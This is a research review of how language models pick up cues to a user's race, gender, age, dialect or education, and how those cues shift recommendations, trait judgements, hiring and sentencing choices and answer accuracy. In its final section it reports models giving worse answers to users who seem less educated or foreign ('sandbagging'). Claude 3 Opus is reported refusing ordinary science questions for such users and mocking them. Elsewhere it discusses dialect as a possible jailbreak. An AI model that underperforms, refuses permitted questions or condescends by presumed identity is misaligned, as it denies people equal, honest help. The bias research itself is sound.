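Cues suggesting that the user was Black or a child significantly changed the recommendations of all five models, while cues suggesting that the user was white did not significantly change any model's recommendations. The models' default recommendations may already have suited a white user, or the white cues may have been weaker. The other six kinds of cue affected only some of the models.

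Where the recommendations changed, dialogues with larger changes usually had larger internal differences. For Black cues, the internal difference correlated with plot distance at 0.49 to 0.82 across models, and with associated films at 0.72 to 0.85. For child cues, the correlations were 0.39 to 0.71 with plot distance and 0.48 to 0.80 with associated films. The highest correlation, 0.87, was with plot distance for Asian cues in Llama. For white cues, the correlation with plot distance never exceeded 0.34.

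Some correlation is to be expected even if the model infers nothing about the user. The more a dialogue differs from its neutral version, the more the resulting activations and films will tend to differ, whatever the difference is about. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate demographic content from the topics that go with it.

The correlation also doesn't appear in every experiment. In *Fair on the Surface?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) gave six families of models a user's favourite books, films or games and changed only a sentence such as "The user is a woman". The correlation between internal and output changes rarely exceeded 0.22. The internal change may have varied too little between users to predict much, because every user had the same sentence, whereas the cues in Yan and colleagues' dialogues differed. Lu and colleagues also found that steering could shrink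 the internal difference up to eightfold while making the recommendations differ more.

### Two cues in one dialogue

Yan and colleagues also wrote dialogues with two cues to one attribute and two to another, such as race and gender. For comparison, they replaced either pair of cues with neutral remarks. If the internal effects simply add up, the differences from the neutral dialogue should satisfy

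v_both = v_race + v_gender

They fitted a separate weight to each term. In Llama, the average weights for race and gender were 0.84 and 0.80; exact addition would give 1 for both. Across all models and pairs of attributes, the weighted sum left about 35% of the length of v_both unexplained, compared with 56% for the better of the two single-cue vectors alone and about 90% for both vectors taken from a different dialogue. So the combined difference contained much of what each pair of cues produced alone.

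The cues' effects on recommendations did not add up in the same way. In the three models used for this test, the plot distance with both kinds of cue was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the two separate distances. For example, if race cues and gender cues each produced a distance of 0.20, both together would produce about 0.25 to 0.29 instead of 0.40.

A list of five films has limited room for two sets of associations, which may explain part of the shortfall. The measure may also contribute, because almost any change in a dialogue can replace a film or two, and adding the separate distances counts this background variation twice.

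### Projecting out a direction

*Projection* measures how much of an activation lies along a direction, so that researchers can subtract that part:

h' = h − α(h·u)u

Here u is a vector of length 1, and α = 1 removes the component along u exactly. Take h = (2, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8). Then h·u = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and

h' = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The new activation has no component along u, since 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. Its component at right angles to u is unchanged.

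With α = 5, the result is (−4, −7), whose component along u is −8. This value of α goes far beyond removing the component and pushes the activation in the opposite direction.

Yan and colleagues obtained u by averaging the internal differences for one attribute across dialogues and subtracting any overlap with the other attribute's direction. They applied the projection at two to six layers of Llama, Mistral and Qwen3-8B, with α between 0.5 and 5, and compared it with a prompt telling the model to ignore the attribute. The share of films associated with the target attribute fell significantly in seven of 18 tests. The table shows five of these seven, in percentage points, at the α that reduced that share most.

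| Model and cues | Removed | Target films, projection | Target films, prompt | Other attribute's films, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, race and gender | Gender | −16.9 | +2.2 | +0.4 |
| Mistral, gender and age | Gender | −3.9 | +5.3 | −0.3 |
| Llama, race and gender | Race | −3.0 | +2.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, race and age | Race | −13.0 | −4.9 | −10.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, gender and age | Gender | −3.0 | +0.7 | −12.8 |

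A fall of 16.9 points is a little less than one film in a list of five. The first three edits left the number of films associated with the other attribute almost unchanged, but in Qwen3-8B, removing gender reduced the number of age-associated films more than the number of gender-associated ones.

The prompt sometimes did better. In four of Llama's six tests, it reduced the target films by 5 to 8 points, while projection slightly increased them. By plot distance, projection matched or beat the prompt in 16 of the 18 tests, and did up to nine times better in Qwen3-8B. But plot distance increases with any change to the list, so it cannot show which attribute's influence the edit removed.

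The largest effects also required going beyond exact removal (α = 1). At α = 1, the fall in Mistral was only 0.9 points, compared with 16.9. Recommendations overlapped with the unedited ones by 76% to 89% at α = 1 and by 39% to 59% at α = 5. General ability declined little, with accuracy on 500 questions from MMLU, a test of school and university subjects, falling by at most 0.6 points at α = 1 and 2.8 points at α = 5.

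### Race and gender in hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used a similar edit on hiring decisions, where the attribute belongs to a job candidate and not to the user. They gave models real résumés from IT workers, varied the names and pronouns to suggest different races and genders, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt also included an instruction against bias.

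These instructions kept the gaps in interview rates small when prompts were short. Adding details such as a company's name and a description of its culture raised the racial gap in Mistral Small 24B from 2 to 11 percentage points. Across models and settings, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in the models' explanations of their decisions, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent identity.

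Setting the component along a demographic direction to zero severely impaired some models, so Karvonen and Marks moved it to a midpoint instead:

h' = h − (h·u − m)u

The number m is halfway between the two groups' average components along u. If these averages are 4 and 2, then m = 3, and the activation (2, 1) from the earlier example becomes (2.6, 1.8). The edit gives every activation component m along u, whichever group the text suggests.

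They applied the edit to four open models, at every token and layer. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every setting and usually below 1. MMLU accuracy fell by 0.1 points in Mistral Small 24B and by 3.7 points in Gemma 3 12B. The edit also raised Gemma 3 12B's overall interview rate in the realistic setting from 53.5% to 67.0%. If two equally large groups differ by 12 points, raising the lower group to the higher group's rate increases the average by only 6 points, so the edit must have done more than equalise the groups.

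Karvonen and Marks also replaced the candidates' names with membership of a college's alumni network. Models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The edit reduced this gap too, although its directions came from separate texts that did not rely on colleges. Those directions therefore represented something that different cues to race have in common.

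### Neurons that contribute to a guess about gender

A direction combines many numbers in an activation, but researchers can also trace an answer to individual neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for *circuits*, small sets of connected components that together produce a behaviour. They estimated each neuron's contribution as

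contribution = activation × gradient

The gradient is how much the output score changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. It was computed in a simplified version of the model.

In one task, a user tells Llama 3.1 8B Instruct about lifting weights at the gym and asks for a Wikipedia-style infobox about themselves. Arora and colleagues began the infobox so that the model had to fill in a gender, and it answered "Male". Across many such examples, one neuron in layer 24 separated the male cases from the others with an AUROC of 1.000. It contributed 5.2% of the output score in male cases and 1.0% in the rest. The best neuron for female cases had an AUROC of 0.90. Two neurons separated non-binary cases almost perfectly, and their automatically generated descriptions mention gender identity and LGBTQ+ people.

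A neuron that only makes the word "Male" more probable would score just as well as one that represents the user's gender. Arora and colleagues did not steer these neurons. They did steer neurons in another task, where suppressing those for Texas led the model to name the capitals of other states. They also note that the model's inferences about users have no fixed token position, which makes them hard to locate in a conversation that never calls for an infobox.

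### What the removed direction represents

Using projection to remove a direction exactly gives good evidence that an answer depended on that direction if the answer changes as expected and a random edit of the same size does not have the same effect. Yan and colleagues made this comparison in Qwen3-8B with race and age cues. Removing the race direction at α = 1 reduced race-associated films by 6.0 points, while the random edit increased them by 0.9.

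If removing an attribute has no effect, the model might still use it through other directions or backup components, or it may make little use of information that a probe can read. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) had Mistral-7B predict how 169 groups of Americans, such as young Democrats, answer survey questions. A probe on one small part of a layer came 21% to 31% closer to the real results than the model's own answers did, but replacing the group named in the prompt changed the model's predictions by less than 2% of their error.

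Conversely, steering along a direction may change a model's output even when ordinary cues have no visible effect. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) found no bias in models' decisions on mortgage applications that differed only in racially associated names. Steering the models' internal representations of race still changed the decisions in one demographic direction, but had little effect in the other.

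Removing a direction can eliminate a cue's effect without showing what the direction represents. If a user mentions Kwanzaa, for example, removing a direction for the user's race could change the list in the same way as removing one for Black culture as a topic. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) found that internal features for race and ethnicity also reflect geography, language, culture and history, and that the emphasis differs between models.

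Yan and colleagues have some evidence against a purely topical explanation. They repeated the removal with directions from dialogues that stated the user's identity. Removing these directions also shifted recommendations away from those for the cued group, though usually less than removing directions from the cues themselves. Stated and implied identities seem to share part of their representation, but a stated identity can also activate representations of cultural topics. A stricter test would take the direction from one kind of cue, such as food, and remove it from conversations with another, such as slang. If this also cancelled the second cue's effect on an answer unrelated to culture, such as a recommended salary, topic would be a much less likely explanation.

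## Dialect and the judgements models make about speakers

Unlike a remark about Kwanzaa, dialect can hint at a user's identity without changing the topic, because people can say the same thing in two dialects. Sociolinguists have used this to study prejudice since 1960, when Lambert and colleagues published the *matched guise* test. As *Aligning to What?* (2025) describes it, each participant hears two recordings of one passage in different accents, or "guises", and answers questions about the speakers. Because the passage is the same, its content can't be the reason if listeners rate one speaker as less intelligent.

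### Comparing the probabilities of trait words

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted the test to language models and called their method *matched guise probing*. They compared Standardized American English with African American English (AAE), a dialect with its own grammatical rules that many African Americans speak. It is also called African American Vernacular English or African American Language. One AAE tweet reads "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream cus they ...", where "be" marks something that happens regularly. The standard version is "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream because they ...".

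Hofmann and colleagues put each version into a frame such as

A person who says "[tweet]" tends to be

and recorded the probability that the next word would be a given trait, such as "lazy". With n pairs of tweets, the score for a trait x is

q(x) = (1/n) Σ ln( p(x | AAE version) / p(x | standard version) )

A positive score means that the model associates the trait more strongly with AAE. Suppose that "lazy" has a probability of 0.004 after one AAE tweet and 0.002 after its standard version. The logarithm of the ratio is ln 2, or 0.69. If the probabilities for a second pair are 0.003 and 0.004, the logarithm is −0.29. The average is 0.20, so AAE makes "lazy" about 1.22 times as probable. The score does not depend on how common the word is, so it can be positive even if the model would rarely generate "lazy" after either version.

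The main collection contained 2,019 AAE tweets with translations into standard English. Hofmann and colleagues also compared 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect, because AAE speakers and other people may tweet about different things. They tested 12 versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, released between 2019 and 2023.

### Traits, jobs and verdicts

The traits were 37 adjectives from surveys, dating from 1933 to 2012, in which Americans chose the words that best described various ethnic groups. Hofmann and colleagues called the associations with AAE *covert* because they never mentioned race in the prompt. To measure *overt* associations, they replaced the tweet with a description such as "the Black person". The table shows the five adjectives with the strongest association in four of the models.

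| Model | Covert (AAE tweets) | Overt (race named) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive |
| RoBERTa | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy | passionate, musical, radical, loud, artistic |
| GPT-3.5 | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic |
| GPT-4 | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |

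The covert associations agreed most with the 1933 survey and were less favourable than those in any of the surveys. But the survey participants judged a named group, while the models were given only examples of a dialect. People may also judge the dialect more harshly than the group. Hofmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which listeners considered a Black speaker more criminal and less educated when the speaker gave an alibi in AAE.

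The models associated AAE speakers slightly less with jobs in general. The average score across 84 occupations was −0.046, so AAE made a typical job about 4.5% less probable. Professor, psychologist and economist were most strongly associated with standard English, while cook, soldier, guard and several jobs in music and entertainment were most strongly associated with AAE. A job's association with AAE accounted for 19% of the variation in occupational prestige. In GPT-3.5 alone it accounted for only 2%, which was not statistically significant.

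For the criminal cases, the prompt presented the tweet as the defendant's statement, though the tweets had nothing to do with any crime. In one test, the defendant was accused of an unspecified crime and the model had to choose between "acquitted" and "convicted". In the other, the defendant had committed first-degree murder and the model had to choose between "life" and "death".

| Model | Convicted: AAE | Convicted: standard | Death: AAE | Death: standard |
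|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67.3% | 63.6% | 39.4% | 29.2% |
| RoBERTa | 72.7% | 60.9% | 33.4% | 30.0% |
| T5 | – | – | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4 | 49.8% | 35.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |

The first test could not be run on T5 because the model's vocabulary lacks the two words. The smaller version of RoBERTa and one version of T5 gave more death sentences to speakers of standard English.

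Hofmann and colleagues calculated these percentages by dividing each outcome's probability with a tweet by its probability without one, then counting the outcome with the higher result. If a tweet raised "death" from 1% to 2% and left "life" at 80%, it would count as a death sentence. The method can detect an influence of dialect, but it does not show how often a model would choose death.

### Model size and human feedback

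To compare models, Hofmann and colleagues calculated *stereotype strength*, the average score for the adjectives in the 1933 stereotype of African Americans minus the average for the other adjectives. They report that covert stereotypes get stronger as models get larger, while overt ones get weaker. T5 fits this pattern well, with covert strength rising from 0.005 to 0.113 and overt strength falling from 0.088 to −0.091 between its smallest and largest versions. GPT-2 is an exception, because its largest version has about 13 times as many parameters as its smallest, but covert strength was 0.087 in one and 0.089 in the other, and overt strength also hardly differed.

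Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained further on human feedback about its answers. When the prompt named race, the average favourability of the top adjectives, on a scale from −2 to 2, rose from −0.22 to 1.05. For AAE tweets it went from −1.15 to −1.03, which was not a significant change. They conclude that human feedback teaches models to mask racist attitudes. A plainer description is that the training changed the words the model predicts after "Black" but had little effect on those it predicts after text in AAE. People who rate answers can easily spot an insult to a named group, but they would not notice that "lazy" had become slightly more probable after a tweet.

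The overt associations that models make when a prompt names a group are not always favourable. Using the same kind of probe, the later paper *Aligning to What?* found unfavourable overt associations with African Americans in all of its models.

### Dialect features, errors and unfamiliar text

The tweets and their translations differ in more than grammar. One translation renders "finna" ("about to") as "finally", and another replaces a racial slur with "guy". Hofmann and colleagues therefore also tested single dialect features in short phrases, such as "she be drinking" against "she's usually drinking". They ran this test and the other controls below on GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, and added GPT-3.5 only for the test of how many features a sentence contains.

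| AAE feature | Example | Stereotype strength |
|---|---|---|
| "Be" for habits | she be drinking | 0.111 |
| "Finna" for the near future | she finna help | 0.070 |
| "Been" without "has" | she been pulling | 0.062 |
| No "is" or "are" | she parking | 0.058 |
| "Ain't" | she ain't walking | 0.054 |
| "-in" for "-ing" | chattin | 0.049 |
| "Stay" for frequent habits | she stay writing | 0.044 |
| No "-s" on the verb | she sing | 0.013 |

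A single AAE feature is enough to produce an effect, since the average strength was significantly above zero for all eight features. The effect was larger with more features, rising from an average strength of 0.029 in sentences with one to 0.069 in sentences of similar length with at least three.

If the models were reacting to apparent mistakes, other mistakes should have the same effect. "He am going" is wrong in both dialects, and its strength was −0.005. Hofmann and colleagues also randomly changed about a quarter of the words in the standard tweets, which produced a strength of 0.048, about half the 0.097 for the AAE tweets. Some of that effect may come from random deletions that imitate AAE, for example by removing "is". The damaged tweets were much harder for the models to predict than the AAE tweets, so unfamiliar text alone cannot explain the stronger associations with AAE.

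A general prejudice against dialects is harder to rule out. In translated stories, the average stereotype strength was 0.029 for AAE, 0.015 for Appalachian English and 0.006 for Indian English. But in RoBERTa, Indian English scored 0.046, close to AAE's 0.053. The measure also uses a stereotype of African Americans, so it could miss a prejudice against Indian English that involves other traits.

None of these controls isolates formality. "Because" is more formal than "cus", and the translators tidied up many of the tweets. In the unrelated set, the standard tweets are informal too, with swearing and "lol", so they give some indication of how much formality matters. Agreement with the 1933 survey was 0.28 for the unrelated tweets, 0.38 for the translated pairs and 0.16 for a random ranking of the adjectives. Formality may therefore contribute to the result for the pairs, although the unrelated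 tweets also differ in topic.

### Newer models and other dialects

Later experiments have mostly asked chat models for explicit ratings. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used the same 2,019 pairs with Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model. The models rated the content of each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as politeness and laziness.

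When the models rated one tweet at a time, they favoured standard English on nearly every trait, but often only slightly. Kondapally and colleagues measured the gap as an effect size, the average difference between the two ratings divided by the standard deviation of the differences. For Llama, three quarters of the traits had an effect below 0.5, the usual threshold for a medium effect. The effect for determination was below 0.2 in all three models and was not significant in Llama.

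The gaps mostly grew when the models rated both versions in the same prompt, and DeepSeek's effects were 52% larger on average. This matters for uses such as ranking job applicants, where a model processes several people's writing together. Training Llama to give both versions the same ratings reduced about half of the effects when it rated tweets separately, but the results were mixed when it rated them together.

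Naming the dialects in a side-by-side prompt increased the gaps further in DeepSeek and the GPT model. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' finding that overt associations are more favourable. But the two tests are quite different, because Kondapally and colleagues add a dialect's name to a tweet, while Hofmann and colleagues name a race and include no tweet.

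*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) is the broadest test of newer models, covering 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Törnberg wrote 15 self-introductions and 20 angry or frustrated messages in standard English, then made AAE versions by applying a list of nine features. The models answered yes-or-no questions about these texts. The table shows how the share of "yes" answers changed with AAE, averaged across models.

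| Question | Change with AAE, in percentage points | Models with a change in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone? | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker? | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable? | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent? | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Attended university? | −6 | 14 of 19 |
| Angry? | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic? | +9 | 18 of 19 |

Törnberg argues that African American English (AAE) has consistent rules and that nothing about it justifies a lower rating for professional tone. A lower rating could still accurately reflect that many workplaces expect standard English. The hiring result is harder to defend because the introductions contain the same information about the applicant.

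AAE made the models far less likely to call someone an educated speaker, but barely changed their answers about whether the person had been to university. The models may have been judging the language more than inferring the speaker's history. However, the introductions deliberately avoided the subject of education, so the models may rarely have answered "yes" about university for either version.

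Each prompt contained ten texts, some in each dialect. This may have enlarged the gaps, given what Kondapally and colleagues found about side-by-side ratings.

*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) introduced models to two writers, one using standard German and one using a dialect, and found mostly moderate to large effects on the models' judgements. The association with friendliness went against the usual stereotype. Rewording the introduction made little difference in Llama-3.1 70B. The design presents the two varieties side by side, so the effects might be smaller if the model judged each writer separately.

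### Dialect and stated identities

In experiments by Weeber and colleagues, stating an identity often had different effects from revealing it through earlier chats. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared stated identities with dialect. They gave Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B the openings of 2,219 Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response.

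The instruction came in six versions. In three, the user described himself as a white, Black or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In the other three, the user stated no identity and wrote in standard English, African American English (AAE) or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Only the instruction was in dialect, and each dialect had a single wording. The AAE version began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this".

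Qwen never refused. Gemma failed to give a proper response in 1,743 of about 13,200 attempts (about 2,200 for each version of the instruction). Only 38 of these failures were outright refusals. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt.

| Instruction | Evasions |
|---|---|
| User says he is Black | 630 |
| User says he is white or Singaporean (two versions combined) | 848 |
| AAE, no stated identity | 116 |
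| Standard English, no stated identity | 95 |
| Singlish, no stated identity | 16 |

AAE led to slightly more evasions than the same request in standard English with no stated identity. This does not support, for AAE, Haq and Saldías's conclusion that dialect works as a "jailbreak" that bypasses safety filters. The large difference is between instructions with and without a self-description. The white and Singaporean descriptions averaged 424 evasions each, so race cannot be the whole explanation. The descriptions also mentioned a job and asked for help, which may have prompted Gemma to respond as if in a conversation and ask for the rest of an unfinished sentence.

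Haq and Saldías estimate that stating a Black identity rather than a white one still had an effect beyond this, making a failure to respond 7.5 percentage points more likely. The estimated increase for AAE compared with standard English was 0.6 points.

Stated identity and dialect also shifted the tone of the responses in opposite directions. A classifier estimated the probability that each response portrayed its subject negatively, and Haq and Saldías subtracted its estimate for the original Wikipedia text. Compared with a stated white identity, this difference was 0.005 lower for a stated Black identity and 0.008 lower for a Singaporean one. Compared with standard English, it was 0.006 higher for AAE and 0.016 higher for Singlish. These changes are tiny on a scale from 0 to 1, and they may reflect the particular instructions, since each dialect had only one wording.

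### Training-data filters and reward models

Hofmann and colleagues suggest that models learn the associations from web text, which includes mocking imitations of AAE. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for AAE in 12 public collections of training text. In most of them, an automatic classifier labelled between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents as AAE, but it labelled only 0.0009% in a collection restricted to educational pages.

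Even these figures are probably too high. Three native speakers of AAE checked a sample from C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the documents. The classifier was least accurate at its highest scores, as only 23% of the documents scoring at least 0.9 contained such features. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

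Much of the text with AAE features that remained in the filtered version of C4 was not everyday AAE. The annotators thought that 51% of these texts were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some came from companies' social media accounts. At least 12% of the documents the classifier had labelled as AAE overlapped with hip hop lyrics. The annotators also judged that about a quarter of the texts reinforced stereotypes, but they disagreed about which ones.

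Developers usually filter such collections before training. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 were more likely to remove documents labelled as AAE than those labelled as white mainstream English. The labels came from the same classifier, so some of the removed documents labelled as AAE may have been lists of search terms, which a quality filter should remove.

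Dialect can also affect later training through *reward models*, which learn from human preferences to score possible answers. Developers then train a chat assistant to produce answers that score highly. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. When a program translated the prompts and answers into AAE, the reward models picked the better answer less often, by 4 percentage points on average. The drop was significant for 12 of the 17 models. One reward model correctly preferred a refusal when the user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, but preferred an answer that supplied a PIN when the request read "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

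All 17 reward models gave higher scores to answers in standard English than to the same answers in African American English (AAE), even when the user's prompt was in AAE. But the AAE versions were translations made with fixed rules, and native speakers had rated texts from one part of the process as only moderately natural. On 2,365 pairs written by people, mostly tweets, the models had no consistent preference. Six favoured standard English, nine favoured AAE, and two showed no significant difference. Tweets without a prompt are unusual input for a reward model, so neither test establishes how these models score natural AAE in conversation.

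### Whether dialect works through race

When African American English (AAE) raises the probability of "lazy", the model may have inferred that the speaker is Black and associated Black people with laziness. Or it may have learned that "finna" and habitual "be" tend to occur near insults, without representing anyone's race. Matched guise probing can't distinguish these explanations because it measures only the change in probability.

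The contrast between overt and covert associations is some evidence that AAE affects models' judgements in ways other than by suggesting a Black speaker. If AAE influenced GPT-4's adjectives only in that way, naming a Black person should have had a similar effect, but it made favourable adjectives more probable. Törnberg found a similar contrast in hiring. Typically Black names made all 19 models more likely to call an applicant hireable, by 3 percentage points on average, whereas AAE reduced the rate by 31 points. A model could still infer race from dialect but respond differently when a prompt states race explicitly, perhaps because of its later training.

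GPT-3.5's association between AAE and music suggests that the model links the dialect to race. The association matches an old stereotype about African Americans and has no obvious connection with bad grammar. But a model trained on many hip hop lyrics could associate the dialect with musicians directly.

The greater effect of sentences with several AAE features also has two possible explanations. Each feature could strengthen the model's estimate that the speaker is Black, or each could directly make "lazy" a little more probable. As with "whilst" and "colour", both could produce the same total effect.

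Karvonen and Marks neutralised directions for race in models making hiring decisions, and the same edit could help separate these explanations. Researchers could derive the directions from names or stated identities, then apply the edit while a model processes matched AAE and standard texts. If this removed the difference in trait words and random edits of the same size did not, dialect would probably share a representation with other cues to race. If the difference remained, the model might link the dialect to those traits without using that representation.

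## Answers that change with who seems to be asking

Dialect can change how a model describes a speaker, but most people use chatbots to get answers. To find out whether some people get worse answers, researchers ask the same question with different cues about the asker and compare the responses. Factual questions make the clearest test because the right answer is the same for everyone.

### Users who seem less educated

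*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) added biographies of "very educated" or "very uneducated" users before questions from TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues' set of questions about popular misconceptions. It reported more wrong answers for the uneducated users and called this *sandbagging*. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) points out that the models were not public and that the study reported no baseline without a biography. Without that baseline, the gap could reflect better answers for educated users, worse answers for uneducated users, or both.

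Poole-Dayan and colleagues added a baseline with no user biography. They gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B all 817 TruthfulQA questions and 1,000 multiple-choice science questions from SciQ. The biographies differed in the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native English speakers than with no biography. On SciQ, only Claude was clearly less accurate for less educated users in general.

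These biographies differed in more than education. Jimmy from Texas "didn't get much schoolin'" and whittles wood, while Alexei describes his Russian village in broken English. In another experiment, the researchers kept the language and hobbies the same within each pair and changed only the education. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and questions | No biography | US, educated | US, less educated | Iran, educated | Iran, less educated |
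|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

GPT-4 no longer showed any significant difference, so its earlier drop may have come from the wording of the biographies. Llama did much worse on science with any biography. It did worse on science for the educated American than for the less educated one, and on TruthfulQA it did best for the less educated Iranian. Only Claude followed the expected pattern, and its performance dropped by far the most for the user who was both Iranian and less educated.

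Refusals explain part of Claude's drop, because they count against accuracy. Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.0% from less educated Americans and 3.6% without a biography. It refused to answer questions from less educated Iranian or Russian users on subjects including nuclear power and human anatomy, but answered the same questions for others. The researchers judged 44% of the refusals to less educated users condescending or mocking. In one, Claude answered a biology question with "Well shucks, them's some mighty big scientific words".

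A replication found no effect. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024, *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*) gave six models, including Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, 750 reasoning problems with educated or uneducated biographies. Either kind of biography lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, which was not significant, and the models did 0.1 points better for uneducated users than for educated ones. These problems did not target misconceptions, so the result does not directly contradict Perez and colleagues. The average could also mask an effect in one model. Education made a difference of about 2.4 points in Claude for the matched American biographies, which would shift a six-model average by only 0.4.

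### Three possible causes

A model could give some users worse answers just by imitating its training text. Careless questions on internet forums may tend to attract careless replies, so a good predictor of text would make a poor answer more probable after a poorly written question. The model wouldn't need to estimate who will read the answer. This explanation fits the experiments in which "Professor Smith" or the address of a trivia site improved a model's answers.

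Alternatively, the model could *adapt to a presumed reader*. A teacher explains electricity differently to a child and to an engineer, and a model may do the same. This is helpful if only the vocabulary changes, but harmful if the facts change too. Some of Claude's refusals cited the reader's background, including one that described a question as "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

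A third possibility is that models learn this behavior during assistant training. Perez and colleagues suggested that human raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that match their own misconceptions. If the text also reveals how much the rater knows, the model can learn to give such answers to people who seem uninformed. Poole-Dayan and colleagues add that training may discourage models from answering when an answer might mislead the user.

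The third explanation overlaps with the second, because assistant training could teach a model to adapt to its reader. It helps to ask separately whether the model responds to the quality of the text or the identity of the reader, and at what stage of training the response appears.

### Changing only the writing

Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024) collected over 12,000 prompts from 124 native and non-native speakers of English for *Native Design Bias*. Each writer received a task and the desired answer, and wrote a prompt meant to produce that answer. The writers did not describe themselves, so their wording was the model's only clue to who they were.

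The differences between native and non-native speakers were small. On tasks with an objectively correct answer, GPT-4o was right for 94% of native speakers' prompts and 93% of non-native speakers', and Qwen1.5 7B for 83% and 82%. GPT-3.5 and Claude Haiku showed no significant difference. On the one subjective task, inferring a rating from a food review, non-native speakers got more accurate answers. GPT-4o was right for 84% of their prompts and 77% of native speakers'. The models often read native speakers' reviews as more positive than the writers intended.

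Reusens and colleagues then told the models to respond as if to a native or a non-native speaker. With true labels, all five models did significantly better for native speakers on the objective tasks. When the labels were swapped, only GPT-4o and Qwen still did. Only the labels differed between the two conditions, so they must have affected the other three models. This is good evidence that models adapt to a presumed reader, although telling them to respond as if to a non-native speaker could itself lead to simpler answers.

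The largest recent test, *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026), covers 34 open-weight models. It uses real requests for help with writing, mostly for stories, summaries, edits and messages. A model translated the Chinese requests into English at four levels of skill, which varied separately for content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics, such as spelling. Another model rated the 34 models' answers from 1 to 5.

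The answers tended to match the request's content, organisation and vocabulary, so a poorly organised request led to a less organised answer. But requests with more spelling or grammar mistakes did not lead to noticeably more of them in the answers. This is a problem for a simple version of the imitation explanation, since a model that merely continued a badly spelled text should also spell badly. Assistant training may have removed the spelling mistakes, which raters notice easily, but left the weak organisation.

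When one aspect of a request was one level higher, the answer scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on quality, compared with about 0.21 points for using a model ten times as large. But the lowest level for content calls for ideas that are "vague, off-topic, or insufficient", and anyone would struggle to answer such a request well. Human judges rated the translations 4.13 out of 5 on average for preserving the meaning, so some requests had probably lost information.

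The same problem affects *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025), which rewrote test questions in the styles of different people. Adding attributes to a single persona changed accuracy by up to 12 percentage points, and the worst results were mostly for personas described as teenage, elderly or without a high school education. On factual questions, different models did badly on the same personas, with a correlation of 0.84. The models may share a bias, or the rewriting may have made some questions harder.

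*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) varied the patient's gender and the style of medical texts while keeping the clinical content the same. Models changed their treatment recommendations more often than clinicians did. The comparison with clinicians is useful because missing information should affect both groups.

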